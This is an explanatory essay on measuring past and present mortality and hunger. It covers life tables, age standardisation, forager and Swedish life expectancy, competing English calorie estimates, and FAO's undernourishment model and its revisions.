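An average can also change because the mix of people changes, which statisticians call a *composition effect*. The invented figures below show deaths of children under five in a world with two regions.

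| | Births, earlier year | Deaths per 1,000 births | Births, later year | Deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer region | 100,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 10 |
| More dangerous region | 100,000 | 200 | 300,000 | 150 |
| World | 200,000 | 110 | 400,000 | 115 |

Both regions became safer, but the world's death rate rose from 110 to 115 because the more dangerous region's share of births grew from half to three-quarters. If each region had kept its original share, the world rate would have fallen to 80. The right figure is 115 for judging the risk an average newborn faces, and 80 for judging whether conditions improved where people live.

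Composition effects in real data are often smaller. Between 1990–92 and 2014–16, Africa's share of the developing world's population rose from about 15% to 19%. Based on FAO's figures, if each region's share had stayed at its 1990–92 level, 12.6% of people in developing regions would have been undernourished in 2014–16, rather than the 12.9% FAO reported.

### How the UN's hunger target changed

In FAO's *Rome Declaration on World Food Security* (1996), governments promised to reduce the number of undernourished people to half "their present level" by 2015. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Millennium Declaration* (2000) instead promised to halve the proportion of people who suffer from hunger. The Millennium Development Goals kept the proportion but moved the starting point back, aiming to halve it "between 1990 and 2015", in the wording given by DVV International's *Millennium Development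 Goals* (2000). The UN applied this target only to developing regions, where the population was growing faster than in the world as a whole.

Each change made the target easier to meet. The table uses estimates that FAO made after changing its method in 2012, and population figures for 2014–16.

| Target | What had to halve | Most hungry people allowed in 2015 | Required cut in their number |
|---|---|---|---|
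| Rome, from 1996 | Number of hungry people worldwide | 466 million | 50% |
| Millennium Declaration, from 2000–02 | Share of the world's people | About 543 million | About 42% |
| Millennium Development Goals, from 1990–92 | Share of people in developing regions | About 704 million | About 29% |

Pogge (2015), in *World hunger books are cooked*, puts the last cut at 27% and accuses the UN of diluting its promise. Sundaram (2015), who coordinated the FAO report that assessed the new goals, also says in *Let's End Chronic Hunger* that they were less ambitious. Some officials seem to have missed the change. The World Food Summit's declaration (2002) wrongly said that the Millennium Declaration had reaffirmed the promise to halve the number of hungry people.

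The starting point of the Rome target is disputed. Pogge counts from 1996, when governments made the promise, which fits the target's words "present level". FAO and Butler (2015), in *Revised hunger estimates accelerate apparent progress towards the MDG hunger target*, count from 1990–92. In FAO's older series, the number of hungry people was 843 million in 1990, 788 million in 1996 and 833 million in 2001, so 1996 was a low point, and starting there makes the target unusually demanding.

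Moving the start of the later target back to 1990 is harder to defend. The General Assembly adopted the Millennium Declaration after the 1990s had ended, so the declaration could not have caused anything that happened in that decade. The number of hungry people worldwide fell by 81 million between 1990–92 and 2000–02, and eastern Asia, which includes China, accounted for 74 million of that.

Switching from a number to a proportion is more reasonable. If a country's population doubles, it has to cut its hunger rate by three-quarters to halve the number of hungry people, yet halving the rate would still greatly reduce each person's risk. But both versions were described as halving hunger. By 2014–16, the share of undernourished people in developing regions had fallen by almost 45%, close enough for FAO to say that the target could be considered achieved. The number of hungry people worldwide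 had fallen by 21% since 1990–92, and by less than 15% since 1996.

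## Comparing death rates and length of life

In the 1750s, life expectancy at birth in Sweden was about 34 years, as the anthropologists Gurven and Kaplan report in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2007). It was low largely because 40% of children died before they turned 15. Those who reached 15 lived to about 55 on average, and the most common age for an adult to die was 72.

Suppose 40% of people die at an average age of 2 and the other 60% at an average age of 55. Life expectancy at birth is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 55, or about 34 years, although few people die near that age.

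### Building a life table

Demographers calculate life expectancy with a *life table*, which follows an imaginary group of babies until the last of them has died. They begin with the death rate at each age, which is the number of deaths in an age group during a year divided by the average number of people in that group. They turn each rate into the chance that someone who enters the age group will die before leaving it:

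*q* = *nm* / (1 + (*n* − *a*)*m*)

Here *q* is the chance of dying, *m* is the death rate per person, *n* is the length of the age group in years, and *a* is the average time that people who die in the age group live after entering it. The table below uses invented rates that produce results close to the Swedish ones.

| Age | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Chance of dying in this age group | Alive at the start | Deaths | Years lived in this age group |
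|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 233 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 860 |
| 1–4 | 41 | 15% | 800 | 120 | 2,900 |
| 5–14 | 12.5 | 12% | 680 | 80 | 6,400 |
| 15–44 | 11 | 28% | 600 | 170 | 15,450 |
| 45–64 | 28 | 44% | 430 | 190 | 6,700 |
| 65 and over | 111 | 100% | 240 | 240 | 2,160 |

In the first row, babies who die live for 0.3 years on average, so the chance of dying is 0.233 / (1 + 0.7 × 0.233), or 20%. Of 1,000 babies, 200 die and 800 move on to the next row. During that first year, the survivors live a total of 800 years and those who die live 60, which makes 860. Repeating this for every row gives a total of 34,470 years, and dividing by the 1,000 babies gives a life expectancy at birth of 34.5 years.

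Life expectancy at 15 comes from the same table. The last three rows add up to 24,310 years lived after 15 by the 600 people who reached that age, an average of about 40 more years each. The same calculation at 45 gives about 21 more years. Life expectancy at birth is the right figure for judging a newborn's prospects, but life expectancy at 15 is better for judging how long adults lived and is safer to use when a society kept poor records of infant deaths.

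### One year's deaths or one generation's

Most published figures are for *period life expectancy*, which is how long people would live on average if one year's death rates at each age stayed the same throughout their lives. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the world's life expectancy at 73.4 years in 2019 and 73.3 in 2023 (Global Issues, *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says*, 2026). It fell to 71.5 in 2021 (The New Indian Express, *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag*, 2026). Babies born in 2021 would live about two years less on average than those born in 2019 only if pandemic death rates lasted throughout their lives.

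Period figures are therefore useful for measuring how bad a particular year was. UN figures reported in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) show that life expectancy fell by about 3.8 years between 1958 and 1960, when famine struck China. But a historian who used 1960 as a baseline would greatly exaggerate later progress.

*Cohort life expectancy* is the average length of life of people born in the same year. When death rates are falling, it is higher than the period figure for the year of birth, because people reach middle age under better conditions than their parents did. Suppose death rates above the age of 45 halve by the time the babies in the table reach that age. Their cohort life expectancy would be 39 years, compared with a period figure of 34.5 for the year they were born. Comparing a cohort figure for one era with a period figure for another could therefore produce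 a gap of several years that comes only from using different measures.

Cohort figures are closer to what people mean by how long a generation lived, but nobody can fully calculate them until nearly everyone in the generation has died. They also reflect lasting damage from childhood. Gurven and Kaplan cite a 2004 study by Finch and Crimmins, which found that a generation's mortality in old age in Sweden and the US depended much more on how many of that generation had died as children than on child mortality when the survivors were old.

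### Crude death rates

For many places and periods, historians have only a *crude death rate*, the number of deaths per 1,000 people per year, not adjusted for age. This can be very misleading because old people die at much higher rates than young adults. In the invented example below, the country with the older population has a lower death rate at every age.

| Age | Younger country: share of people | Deaths per 1,000 | Older country: share of people | Deaths per 1,000 | Standard population |
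|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 40% | 8 | 20% | 1 | 30% |
| 15–64 | 55% | 4 | 55% | 2 | 60% |
| 65 and over | 5% | 60 | 25% | 40 | 10% |
| Crude death rate | | 8.4 | | 11.3 | |
| Age-standardised rate | | 10.8 | | 5.5 | |

The older country has the higher crude rate because a quarter of its people are over 65. *Age standardisation* removes this effect by applying each country's death rates to the same mix of ages, the standard population in the last column. For the younger country, this gives 0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.8.

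The choice of standard population affects the size of the gap. The younger country's rate is about twice the older country's with the standard used here, but only 1.7 times as high if the older country's age distribution is the standard. If one country were safer for children and the other for the old, the choice could reverse the ranking. Life expectancy avoids this problem because a life table uses only the death rate at each age, regardless of how many people are that age.

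Death counts have the same weakness as crude rates. For example, WHO estimates that deaths from dementia tripled between 2000 and 2023, but this is partly because many more people now live long enough to get it.

A crude death rate can still give a rough life expectancy if the population is *stationary*, meaning that births equal deaths and the death rate at each age stays the same. Suppose 100 babies are born every year and live for 27 years on average. The population is then 100 × 27, or 2,700, and 100 of them die each year, which is 37 per 1,000. In general:

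crude death rate = 1,000 / life expectancy at birth

A crude death rate of 37 per 1,000, about the level estimated for India in the 1880s, corresponds to a life expectancy of about 27 years.

Real populations are rarely stationary. Gurven and Kaplan's data for Sweden in 1751–59 include 457,589 deaths over 16.9 million years of life, or 27 per 1,000 a year. The formula gives a life expectancy of 37 years, three more than they report. Sweden's population was growing, which explains some of the difference.

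Population growth distorts the formula less when many children die. If the population in the life table grew by 1% a year, its crude death rate would be about 28.4 per 1,000, and the formula would give 35 years instead of the correct 34.5. A growing population has fewer old people but more babies, and when so many infants die, the two effects nearly cancel out. They don't cancel out in a modern population, and for the younger country in the last table the formula would give a life expectancy of 119.

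### Records from Sweden, England and Rome

Sweden has the best early records. From 1749 the clergy reported the numbers and ages of both the living and the dead to the government, so historians can calculate death rates directly. Some newborns who died within days probably went unrecorded, but later estimates for other countries depend on far more guesswork.

English parish registers record burials but not how many people were alive, so E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield had to estimate the population as well as the deaths in *The Population History of England 1541–1871* (1981). They took counts from the registers of 404 of the country's roughly 10,000 parishes, corrected them for people the clergy had missed, such as religious dissenters and babies who died before baptism, and scaled them up to the whole country. Then they worked backwards from the 1871 census, adding deaths, subtracting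 births and allowing for migration to find the earlier population. Their estimates of life expectancy are mostly between 30 and 40 years and show no steady rise before the late 18th century.

Wrigley and Schofield's corrections affect the estimated level of mortality most. If clergymen failed to record more dead babies than Wrigley and Schofield assumed, true life expectancy was lower than their estimates throughout the period. The timing of the worst years is more reliable, because an epidemic that doubled burials is obvious even in incomplete registers. Historians have also traced families through the registers to find people's ages at death, but this works best for families who stayed in one parish, and they may have been healthier or less healthy than those who moved.

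Ancient Rome left no usable national records of deaths, so historians rely on *model life tables*, which demographers built from later populations with good records, mostly European ones of the 19th and 20th centuries. If a historian knows roughly how many people survived from one age to another, the matching model supplies the death rates at all other ages. In *The Demography of Roman Egypt* (1994), Roger Bagnall and Bruce Frier did this with about 300 surviving census returns and put women's life expectancy at birth in the low twenties. For the empire as a whole, historians usually assume a life expectancy at birth of 20 to 30 years.

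That range is plausible, but the models can't confirm it. The Egyptian returns leave out many infants, so the infant mortality comes from the model, and it has a large effect on the result. Few of the populations behind the models had a life expectancy as low as 25. Child and adult mortality also don't always go together. Gurven and Kaplan find that about two-thirds of children reached 15 among both the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, and the Gainj, farmers in Papua New Guinea. Those who did lived another 38 years on average among the Ache and 30 among the Gainj, although the ages of older Gainj are uncertain. A historian who assumed that the two groups had similar adult mortality because their child mortality was similar could be wrong by eight or nine years.

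### What recent foragers can tell us

To learn about people who left no records, Gurven and Kaplan combined studies of twentieth-century groups who had little or no modern medicine. For five groups of hunter-gatherers, life expectancy at birth ranged from 21 to 37 years. On average, 57% of children reached 15, and 64% of those went on to reach 45. Those who reached 45 could expect to live another 21 years. Among the groups with good data, including some who also farmed, the most common age at death for adults was between 68 and 78.

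These findings show that living past 40 or 50 was not rare in such societies, but they don't show that most adults lived to 72. In most of the groups without modern amenities, only about a quarter of adult deaths occurred at or after the most common age at death.

The five hunter-gatherer life tables are based on only about 800 deaths, compared with more than 450,000 for Sweden. Few of the people studied knew their age in years, so researchers often ranked them from youngest to oldest and estimated birth dates from the few that were known. An error of ten years in the age of a few old people can noticeably change a life table this small.

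A more serious doubt is whether these groups resemble foragers of the distant past. Contact with outsiders killed about 40% of the Ache in less than a decade, mainly through disease. Gurven and Kaplan exclude those years, but other groups had traded with farmers or lost land to settlers long before anyone studied them. Kim Hill and colleagues argue in *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* (2007) that the Hiwi of Venezuela, who had high rates of violence, may be a better guide to Stone Age life than the groups researchers usually cite.

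The disagreement is largely about young adults. Gurven and Kaplan put their risk of death at about 1% a year, while Hawks's *High adult mortality in some contemporary hunter-gatherers* gives about 2% for the Hiwi. At 1% a year, 74 of every 100 people who reach 15 also reach 45, compared with 55 at 2%. Some researchers have suggested rates as high as 6% for Neanderthals, at which 16 would. Estimates from prehistoric skeletons also imply very high adult mortality, but they have their own biases.

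Population growth provides a check on forager life tables. Forager women in Gurven and Kaplan's wider sample had 5.7 children on average, and about 55% of children reached 15, which implies growth of about 1% a year. At that rate, a band of 100 people would become two million in 1,000 years. According to Our World in Data's *Child mortality in the past*, the world's population grew by only 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700. Past foragers must therefore have had fewer children or higher mortality than the groups in the sample, at least some of the time. Gurven and Kaplan suggest that populations may have grown for long periods and then crashed. If so, life tables from ordinary years leave out the crashes and make forager life look safer than it was.

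### Deaths of children, then and now

The broadest estimate of past child mortality comes from Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*. They collected rates for 20 forager and 43 historical populations and found that about 27% of babies died in their first year and 47.5% died before adulthood. They consider these estimates conservative, because many societies kept no record of dead infants and infants' small bones decay quickly.

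Other estimates are somewhat lower. Karnofsky's *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* gives a rough average of another collection of forager studies, in which 20% of children died before the age of one and 35% before 15. Among Gurven and Kaplan's hunter-gatherers, 43% died before 15. All of these are averages across societies, so a group of a few hundred people can count as much as a whole country. But the estimates, which range from 35% to 50%, differ much less from each other than from today's rate.

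UNICEF estimates that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, which is about 3.7% of the roughly 132 million births a year. The under-five death rate has fallen by 60% since 1990. It is still 57 times as high in the most dangerous country as in the safest, but Karnofsky notes that no country now loses more than 15% of its children before they turn 15. Even the worst-off countries are far safer for children than the average society in any of these studies.

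Much of the decline is recent, even in rich countries. In England and Wales, one baby in six still died before its first birthday in the late 19th century, compared with one in 50 in the early 1960s, according to OHE's *Infants at Risk*.

Life expectancy shows a similar change. In the UN series, world life expectancy rises from 46.4 years in 1950 to about 73.8 in 2026. Muehlhauser quotes Max Roser's finding that no country today has a lower life expectancy than the leading countries had in 1800. These modern figures are partly estimates too, because many poor countries don't register all deaths. But an error of a year or two would hardly affect a comparison with 1750.

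### Who gained the extra years

Karnofsky points out that in Sweden, people who had reached the age of 10 began to live much longer after about 1800, so the common claim that life expectancy rose only because fewer children died is wrong there. Changing child survival and adult lifespan one at a time gives an estimate of how much each contributed. The table starts from Gurven and Kaplan's figures for Sweden and ends with the world in 2023, assuming that about 96% of children now reach 15.

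| | Children who reach 15 | Further years of life at 15 | Life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1751–59 | 60% | 40 | 34 |
| Only children become safer | 96% | 40 | 53 |
| Only adults become safer | 60% | 61 | 47 |
| World, 2023 | 96% | 61 | 73 |

Safer childhoods alone would have added 19 years, and safer adulthoods alone would have added 13. The other seven years needed both, because a child saved from smallpox gains more if adults live to 76 than if they live to 55. Depending on how those seven years are divided, safer childhoods account for between about half and two-thirds of the gain. The proportions would differ with another starting point, but safer adulthoods account for a large part of the gain on any reasonable split.

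The risk of death has fallen most for the young. The hunter-gatherers in Gurven and Kaplan's study died at more than 100 times the rate of Americans in 2002 in early childhood, five times the rate at age 50 and three times the rate at 70.

Future gains in life expectancy will have to come mostly from lower death rates among adults. If every child in the world now survived to 15, life expectancy at birth would rise by only about three years. When life expectancy rises more slowly, it could therefore mean that a society has already prevented most child deaths, rather than that its health system is failing.

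### Longer lives and years in ill health

A longer life could contain more suffering if the extra years are mostly years of illness. But in 1980, the physician James Fries predicted that better prevention would delay disability by more than it delayed death. The evidence contradicts his prediction, at least for the period since 1990.

Researchers measure this with *healthy life expectancy*, which subtracts time lost to ill health from life expectancy. A study in *The Lancet Public Health* found that the gap between the two widened from 8.8 years in 1990 to 10.7 in 2023, as reported in HealthDay's *Global morbidity gap increased 21.9 percent from 1990 to 2023*. The gap grew in 203 of 204 countries and territories, and the share of life spent in poor health rose from 13.6% to 14.5%. But healthy life expectancy also rose, from about 56 to 63 years, according to HealthDay's *People living longer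 but spending more years with illness and disability*. People gained roughly seven healthy years and two unhealthy ones, which most would probably prefer to gaining neither.

Researchers calculated the figure of 10.7 years by weighting each condition by its severity, so ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 count as two years lost. Someone could therefore lose 10.7 healthy years by having fairly mild conditions for several decades.

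Nobody can calculate the gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy for 1750, because no one surveyed people's health then. The measure would also make an era in which illness killed quickly look healthier than it was. Before doctors began using insulin in 1922, a child with type 1 diabetes usually died within a few years, adding few unhealthy years to the total. A child with the disease today may live another 60 years, all of which count as partly unhealthy. Degenerative disease caused only about 9% of deaths among the groups Gurven and Kaplan studied, while noncommunicable diseases, a broader category, caused 74% of deaths worldwide in 2023. The difference is mostly due to how many people used to die of infections first.

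Death rates can also miss suffering that doesn't kill. WHO's figures for life expectancy in 2019 and 2023 are almost identical, but between those years the age-standardised rate of healthy life lost to anxiety disorders rose by nearly 45%. A historian with only burial records could not detect this increase, some of which may come from better diagnosis.

Grief is probably the strongest link between mortality and suffering. If 47.5% of children died before growing up and each death were independent, a mother of six would have had a 98% chance of losing at least one child. At today's global average, a mother of two has about an 8% chance of losing one before age 15. Deaths cluster in poor and unhealthy families, so fewer than 98% of mothers in the past lost a child, but such a loss was still an ordinary part of being a parent.

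## Comparing everyday hunger

People use the word *hunger* for four different things. Historians usually estimate *food supply per head*, the calories available for people to eat divided by the population. Nutritionists ask whether people eat as much energy as their bodies use. Doctors look for physical signs such as *stunting*, where a child is far shorter than healthy children of the same age. Since 2014, FAO has asked people whether a lack of money or other resources made them skip meals or go a whole day without eating.

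These measures can easily give different results. A farm labourer may eat more than an office worker and still lose weight. A child with constant diarrhoea may be stunted despite eating enough, because the body absorbs too little of the food. A country may have plenty of food per head while its poorest families go without.

Food supply is the only measure with estimates that reach far back, in England to the 1270s. Evidence on what poor English families ate is good from the 1790s, when David Davies and Frederick Morton Eden published household budgets, but historians disagree about how typical those families were. Records of adult height go back further than these budgets, though height depends on disease as well as food. There are no national surveys of child stunting, or of people's own experience of hunger, from before 1900.

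### England around 1750

Historians still disagree about how much food England had, even though its farm records are some of the best in the world. *Agricultural Output, Calories and Living Standards in England* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2012) compares estimates by Robert Allen, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, Craig Muldrew, and Roderick Floud and colleagues. The table gives calories per person per day. Some figures are for a nearby year, and Muldrew's second figure is for 1770.

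| | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew | 3,579 | 5,047 | 3,977 | – |
| Allen | 3,255 | 3,803 | 2,938 | 2,525 |
| Floud and colleagues, using farm accounts | 2,229 | 2,515 | 2,439 | 2,544 |
| Floud and colleagues, using reports from the time | 2,229 | 2,327 | 2,472 | 2,504 |
| Broadberry and colleagues | 2,162 | 2,248 | 2,165 | 2,104 |

Even the direction of change is in dispute. Allen estimates that the food supply fell by a third between 1750 and 1850, while Broadberry's team finds little change. The Floud figures come from *How Many Calories?* (2015), in which Harris, Floud and Hong corrected estimates they had previously worked on. A spreadsheet error had removed between 227 and 278 calories of wheat from the 1750 figures. With the error corrected, the version using farm accounts shows calories falling between 1750 and 1800 rather than rising.

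Allen's estimate for 1750 is 1,555 calories, or 69%, above Broadberry's. Part of the gap arises because Allen counts about 7.0 million acres under grain, peas and beans, compared with Broadberry's 6.3 million, although Allen's figure includes Wales. The largest difference is in rye, where Allen counts 500,000 acres and Broadberry only 60,000. Kelly and Ó Gráda think Broadberry's rye figure is almost certainly wrong, and that a more realistic one would add about 300 calories to his total.

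Another part of the gap comes from livestock. Allen estimates that there were 1.55 million cows and Broadberry 460,000, though they agree closely on how much milk each cow gave. As a result, Allen gets 841 calories a day from animals, while Broadberry gets 319 from meat and dairy, then adds a flat 200 for fish and poultry. Potatoes account for roughly 130 calories more, but that figure is uncertain because nobody knows how many were fed to pigs and cattle. The units add to the uncertainty, since Harris and colleagues found that a bushel of potatoes weighed 56 pounds in Middlesex and 220 in Cornwall.

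Rye, animals and potatoes explain about 750 of the 1,555 calories. Most of the remaining 800 probably comes from differences in how much of each harvest reached people as food. Farmers kept some grain for seed and fed some to animals, millers removed the husks and bran, and some spoiled. In 1996, Broadberry's co-authors Mark Overton and Bruce Campbell estimated that people in 1800 ate 61% of the calories in the wheat harvest but only 12% of those in the oat harvest, because horses ate most of the oats and milling removed 44% of the rest.

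Muldrew's much higher totals show how much these assumptions can change an estimate. Muldrew counts 67 million of the 81 million bushels of oats harvested in 1800 as food for people. Kelly and Ó Gráda calculate that only 23 to 49 million bushels remained after setting aside seed and feed for England's roughly 900,000 horses. Muldrew also assumes that brewing loses 27% of the calories in barley, while Broadberry assumes 70%. Kelly and Ó Gráda checked the loss against Adam Smith's remark that London brewers got up to three barrels of porter from a quarter (eight bushels) of malt, which implies a loss of about 66%.

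After reviewing each item, Kelly and Ó Gráda suggest cutting Muldrew's 1770 figure by about 1,100 calories, to just under 4,000, and raising Broadberry's 1750 figure by 600 to 650, to nearly 2,900. They call their changes to Muldrew's crop figures highly approximate. Using another published estimate of the land under crops would also raise the corrected Floud figures by about 140 calories. I therefore put most weight on the range from 2,300 to 2,900, but the evidence doesn't rule out a figure as high as Allen's.

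### What people needed

Whether 2,300 calories a day was enough depends on who was eating them. Nutritionists estimate an adult's needs like this:

energy needed = basal metabolic rate × activity level

The *basal metabolic rate* is the energy a body uses at complete rest. By the standard UN equation, it is about 1,600 calories a day for a young man weighing 60 kg and 1,820 for one weighing 75 kg. A person's daily energy need is this rate multiplied by an activity level, which is about 1.55 for light work and 2.25 for heavy work. A 60 kg farm labourer would therefore need about 3,600 calories a day, over a quarter more than the 2,820 needed by a 75 kg office worker.

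Age matters too, because children need less food than adults. If adults need an average of 2,800 calories a day and children under 15 need 1,700, a population that is 36% children needs about 2,400 per person, while one that is 18% children needs about 2,600. England's population became younger in the late 18th century, so it could have had slightly less food per head by 1800 without anyone being worse fed.

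Disease increases how much food people need, since a fever raises the body's energy use by roughly a tenth for each degree Celsius, and gut infections stop people from absorbing what they eat. Two populations with the same diet can therefore differ in how well nourished they are. Cold has a smaller effect. Kelly and Ó Gráda calculate that people in 1800 needed only about 40 fewer calories a day than their medieval ancestors if their surroundings were two degrees warmer.

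The effect of changes in work on food needs is harder to estimate. The share of English men working in farming fell from about 68% in 1522 to 36% in 1800, which probably reduced the average need for food. But people also seem to have worked more days a year, perhaps enough to cancel out that reduction.

Some of the energy in food is lost in digestion. Schneider (2013), in *Inescapable hunger?*, estimates that this loss was 12.7% of English calories in 1700 but only 4.9% in 1909, because diets had changed. Subtracting these losses from the Floud series lowers the 1700 figure from 2,229 to about 1,950 calories and the 1909–13 figure from 2,977 to about 2,830, so the increase between the two dates becomes 45% instead of 34%. Pregnancy and breastfeeding used about another 2.5%.

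### Were the English too hungry to work?

The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that a large part of the workforce in 18th-century England and France ate too little to work hard all year. He estimated how the average food supply was divided between rich and poor, then compared each group's share with the calories that work requires. In the estimates for 1800 by Floud and his co-authors, who included Fogel, the poorest tenth had 1,872 calories per adult man, with women and children counted as fractions of a man. Kelly and Ó Gráda applied the same distribution to Broadberry's average for the 1750s and got 1,701 calories, almost all of which a 60 kg man would use lying in bed.

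Muldrew takes the opposite view, that English labourers ate well, which allowed them to work so hard. Muldrew's calorie totals are too high, but even after reducing them, Kelly and Ó Gráda think a reasonably well-fed workforce is plausible.

Their best evidence comes from bad harvests. According to Broadberry's data, farm output was at least 20% below trend in 14 of the years between 1550 and 1800, and the shortfalls of 1594–97, 1629–31 and 1709–10 each totalled at least half a year's output. Only the first caused a nationwide famine. If the poorest tenth had already been living on 1,700 calories a day in normal years, the other two should have killed enormous numbers of people, because poor relief and imported grain could not have made up such large losses. One weakness is that the output figures after 1500 come from indirect evidence and may exaggerate how much harvests varied.

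Kelly and Ó Gráda also argue from income. Broadberry's team estimates that English income per head trebled between about 1260 and the mid-18th century, with almost no lasting rise in calories. People usually buy more food as they get richer, at least if they start out poor. Even if a 10% rise in income increased calories by only 2%, a trebling would have increased them by about a quarter. Broadberry's figures also show similar food supplies in England and France in 1800, although English workers earned roughly twice as much and were taller.

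This reasoning is sensible, but if a historian raises a food estimate because incomes were rising, the new estimate can't then serve as independent evidence that life was getting better, because it depends on the income data.

Fogel's claim now looks too strong. Harris and colleagues, who worked with Fogel on the original figures, accept that there may have been enough food to meet the whole population's needs somewhat before 1850, the date they gave earlier. They still think that for much of the 19th century many people risked eating too little, because the poor got less than an equal share.

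### How FAO estimates undernourishment

FAO has the same problem as Fogel, since it can't measure what everyone in the world eats. It therefore models the share of people who eat less than its minimum, which it calls the *prevalence of undernourishment*:

prevalence of undernourishment = *P*(*x* < *m*)

Here *x* is the usual daily energy intake of a randomly chosen person, *m* is the minimum requirement, and *P* is the probability that *x* is below *m*. FAO needs three numbers to calculate this probability for a country.

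The average intake comes from national accounts of food production, trade and use, minus an allowance for waste in shops and homes. The spread around that average comes from household surveys, and FAO expresses it as a *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. FAO calculates the minimum requirement from the population's ages, sexes and heights, assuming that people do light work and are at the low end of a healthy weight.

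Suppose the average intake is 2,400 calories, the coefficient of variation is 0.28 and the minimum requirement is 1,800. If intakes follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of people who eat a lot, 18% of people are undernourished. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Undernourished |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Average intake rises to 2,500 | 15% |
| Coefficient of variation falls to 0.25 | 15% |
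| Minimum requirement rises to 2,000 | 30% |

Small errors in these numbers can therefore produce large errors in the result. Many countries also go years without a new household survey, so FAO has to estimate how the spread has changed since the last one.

### The 2012 revision

In its 2010 report, FAO estimated that the number of undernourished people had risen from 843 million in 1990–92 to 925 million in 2010, after passing one billion in 2009. In 2012, it replaced the whole series with one that fell from one billion in 1990–92 to 868 million in 2010–12.

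Most of the reversal came from the starting figure, which was revised up by 157 million, while the latest figure was revised down by 57 million. The *share* of people who were undernourished fell in both series, from about 16% to 13% in the old one and from 18.6% to 12.5% in the new one. The dispute is therefore about how fast the share fell and whether it fell fast enough to outweigh population growth.

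FAO had updated its figures for population, food supply and people's heights, begun subtracting food lost in shops and markets, and changed the shape of the curve. It had also dropped the very high number for 2009, which came from a separate projection of the effects of the financial crisis and high food prices.

Critics, including Pogge, found the timing suspicious, because the deadline for the UN's hunger target was only three years away. They also object to the method. A rickshaw driver may need twice the energy that FAO's minimum allows for, and someone who starves for three months before each harvest may not count as hungry if they eat enough over the whole year. The measure also leaves out people who get enough calories but too few vitamins. FAO's own calculations with a threshold for normal activity put the number of people without enough food well above a billion.

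FAO's statisticians reply that the old series rested on outdated data, and that they recalculated every year back to 1990. They chose a low minimum because people's needs vary and nobody knows which individuals do heavy work. If FAO drew the line at the average requirement, it would count about half of a well-fed population as hungry, since about half of people need less than the average. They accept that the indicator is narrow and have added others.

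The critics are right that FAO's figure is a low estimate of how many people go short of food. But the old series also used a calorie minimum for light work and ignored vitamins, so these objections don't explain why the trend reversed. Whether the new trend is right depends on whether FAO's new data for 1990 are better than its old data. Child stunting is a partial check because researchers measure it differently. It fell from about 40% of young children in 1990 to 26.4% in 2012 (the 2012 figure is from UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026)). Cleaner water and less disease would also have reduced stunting, but a fall that large makes a real decline in hunger rates more likely.

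### Current figures and earlier editions

FAO, UNICEF and three other UN agencies estimate in their 2026 report that 645 million people (range 608 to 696 million), or 7.8% of the world's population, were undernourished in 2025. They also estimate from surveys that about 2.1 billion people, or 25.8%, were moderately or severely food insecure, which means that they sometimes had to settle for less or worse food.

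The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Raja (2026), in *UN*, reports that the rate of undernourishment in Asia was a quarter lower in 2025 than in 2015, while moderate or severe food insecurity there was a few percentage points higher. Both may be correct, because a family that replaces vegetables and eggs with cheap rice after prices rise can get enough calories and still report that it had to eat worse food.

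The agencies revise their figures for earlier years in every edition, so the figure for a given year can depend on the edition, or *data vintage*, it comes from. The left-hand column below is from FAO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2025*.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Undernourished in 2015 | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Undernourished in 2022 | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| Undernourished in 2024 | 8.2% (673 million) | 8.1% (about 659 million) |
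| Undernourished in 2025 | – | 7.8% (645 million) |
| Moderately or severely food insecure in 2024 | 28.0% | 27.1% |

In the newer edition, the undernourishment rate fell from 8.0% in 2015 to 7.8% in 2025. Taking the 2015 rate from the older edition, 7.7%, would turn that fall into a rise. The agencies report that the number of hungry people fell by 14 million in a year, but comparing the two editions' headline numbers, 673 million and 645 million, would give a fall of 28 million.

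Some revisions are larger. In its 2024 edition, FAO estimated that 733 million people were undernourished in 2023, and a year later it lowered that estimate to 688 million. FAO explains that its early estimates of the food supply had been too low for many countries and that new surveys in India had found less inequality in what people eat. India has more than a sixth of the world's population, so a revision to its coefficient of variation alone can noticeably change the global rate. FAO urges readers not to compare figures from different editions.

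Revisions can't correct for data that were never collected. According to Knowledge4Policy's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), the survey measure has no published estimates for Somalia or Syria, and none for Sudan after 2018, all places where hunger is likely to be severe. At the United Nations' *Press Conference by Máximo Torero*, a World Food Programme official said that aid cuts had made it harder to collect data. This selection effect could make the world look better fed just as conditions get worse. The agencies' figures describe chronic hunger, while separate assessments cover food crises and famine.

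### Joining the series to the past

No one can extend FAO's estimates of undernourishment to before 1900 with any confidence. FAO has made them only since 1975, and they require a country's average calorie intake, the spread around that average and a minimum requirement. Historians still disagree about the average for England. The table below puts their figures for about 1750 into a model like FAO's. It uses a coefficient of variation of 0.28, close to what Floud and colleagues assume for 1800, and adds a higher minimum for a population that does heavier work.

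| Average calories per person | Below 1,800 | Below 2,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadberry: 2,248 | 25% | 52% |
| Broadberry with Kelly and Ó Gráda's changes: about 2,875 | 6% | 20% |
| Allen: 3,803 | 0.5% | 3% |

Estimates of how many English people were undernourished in 1750 range from almost nobody to half the population, depending on the choices historians make. Any claim that hunger was higher or lower then than the 7.8% of 2025 therefore depends mostly on which historian's estimate is used.

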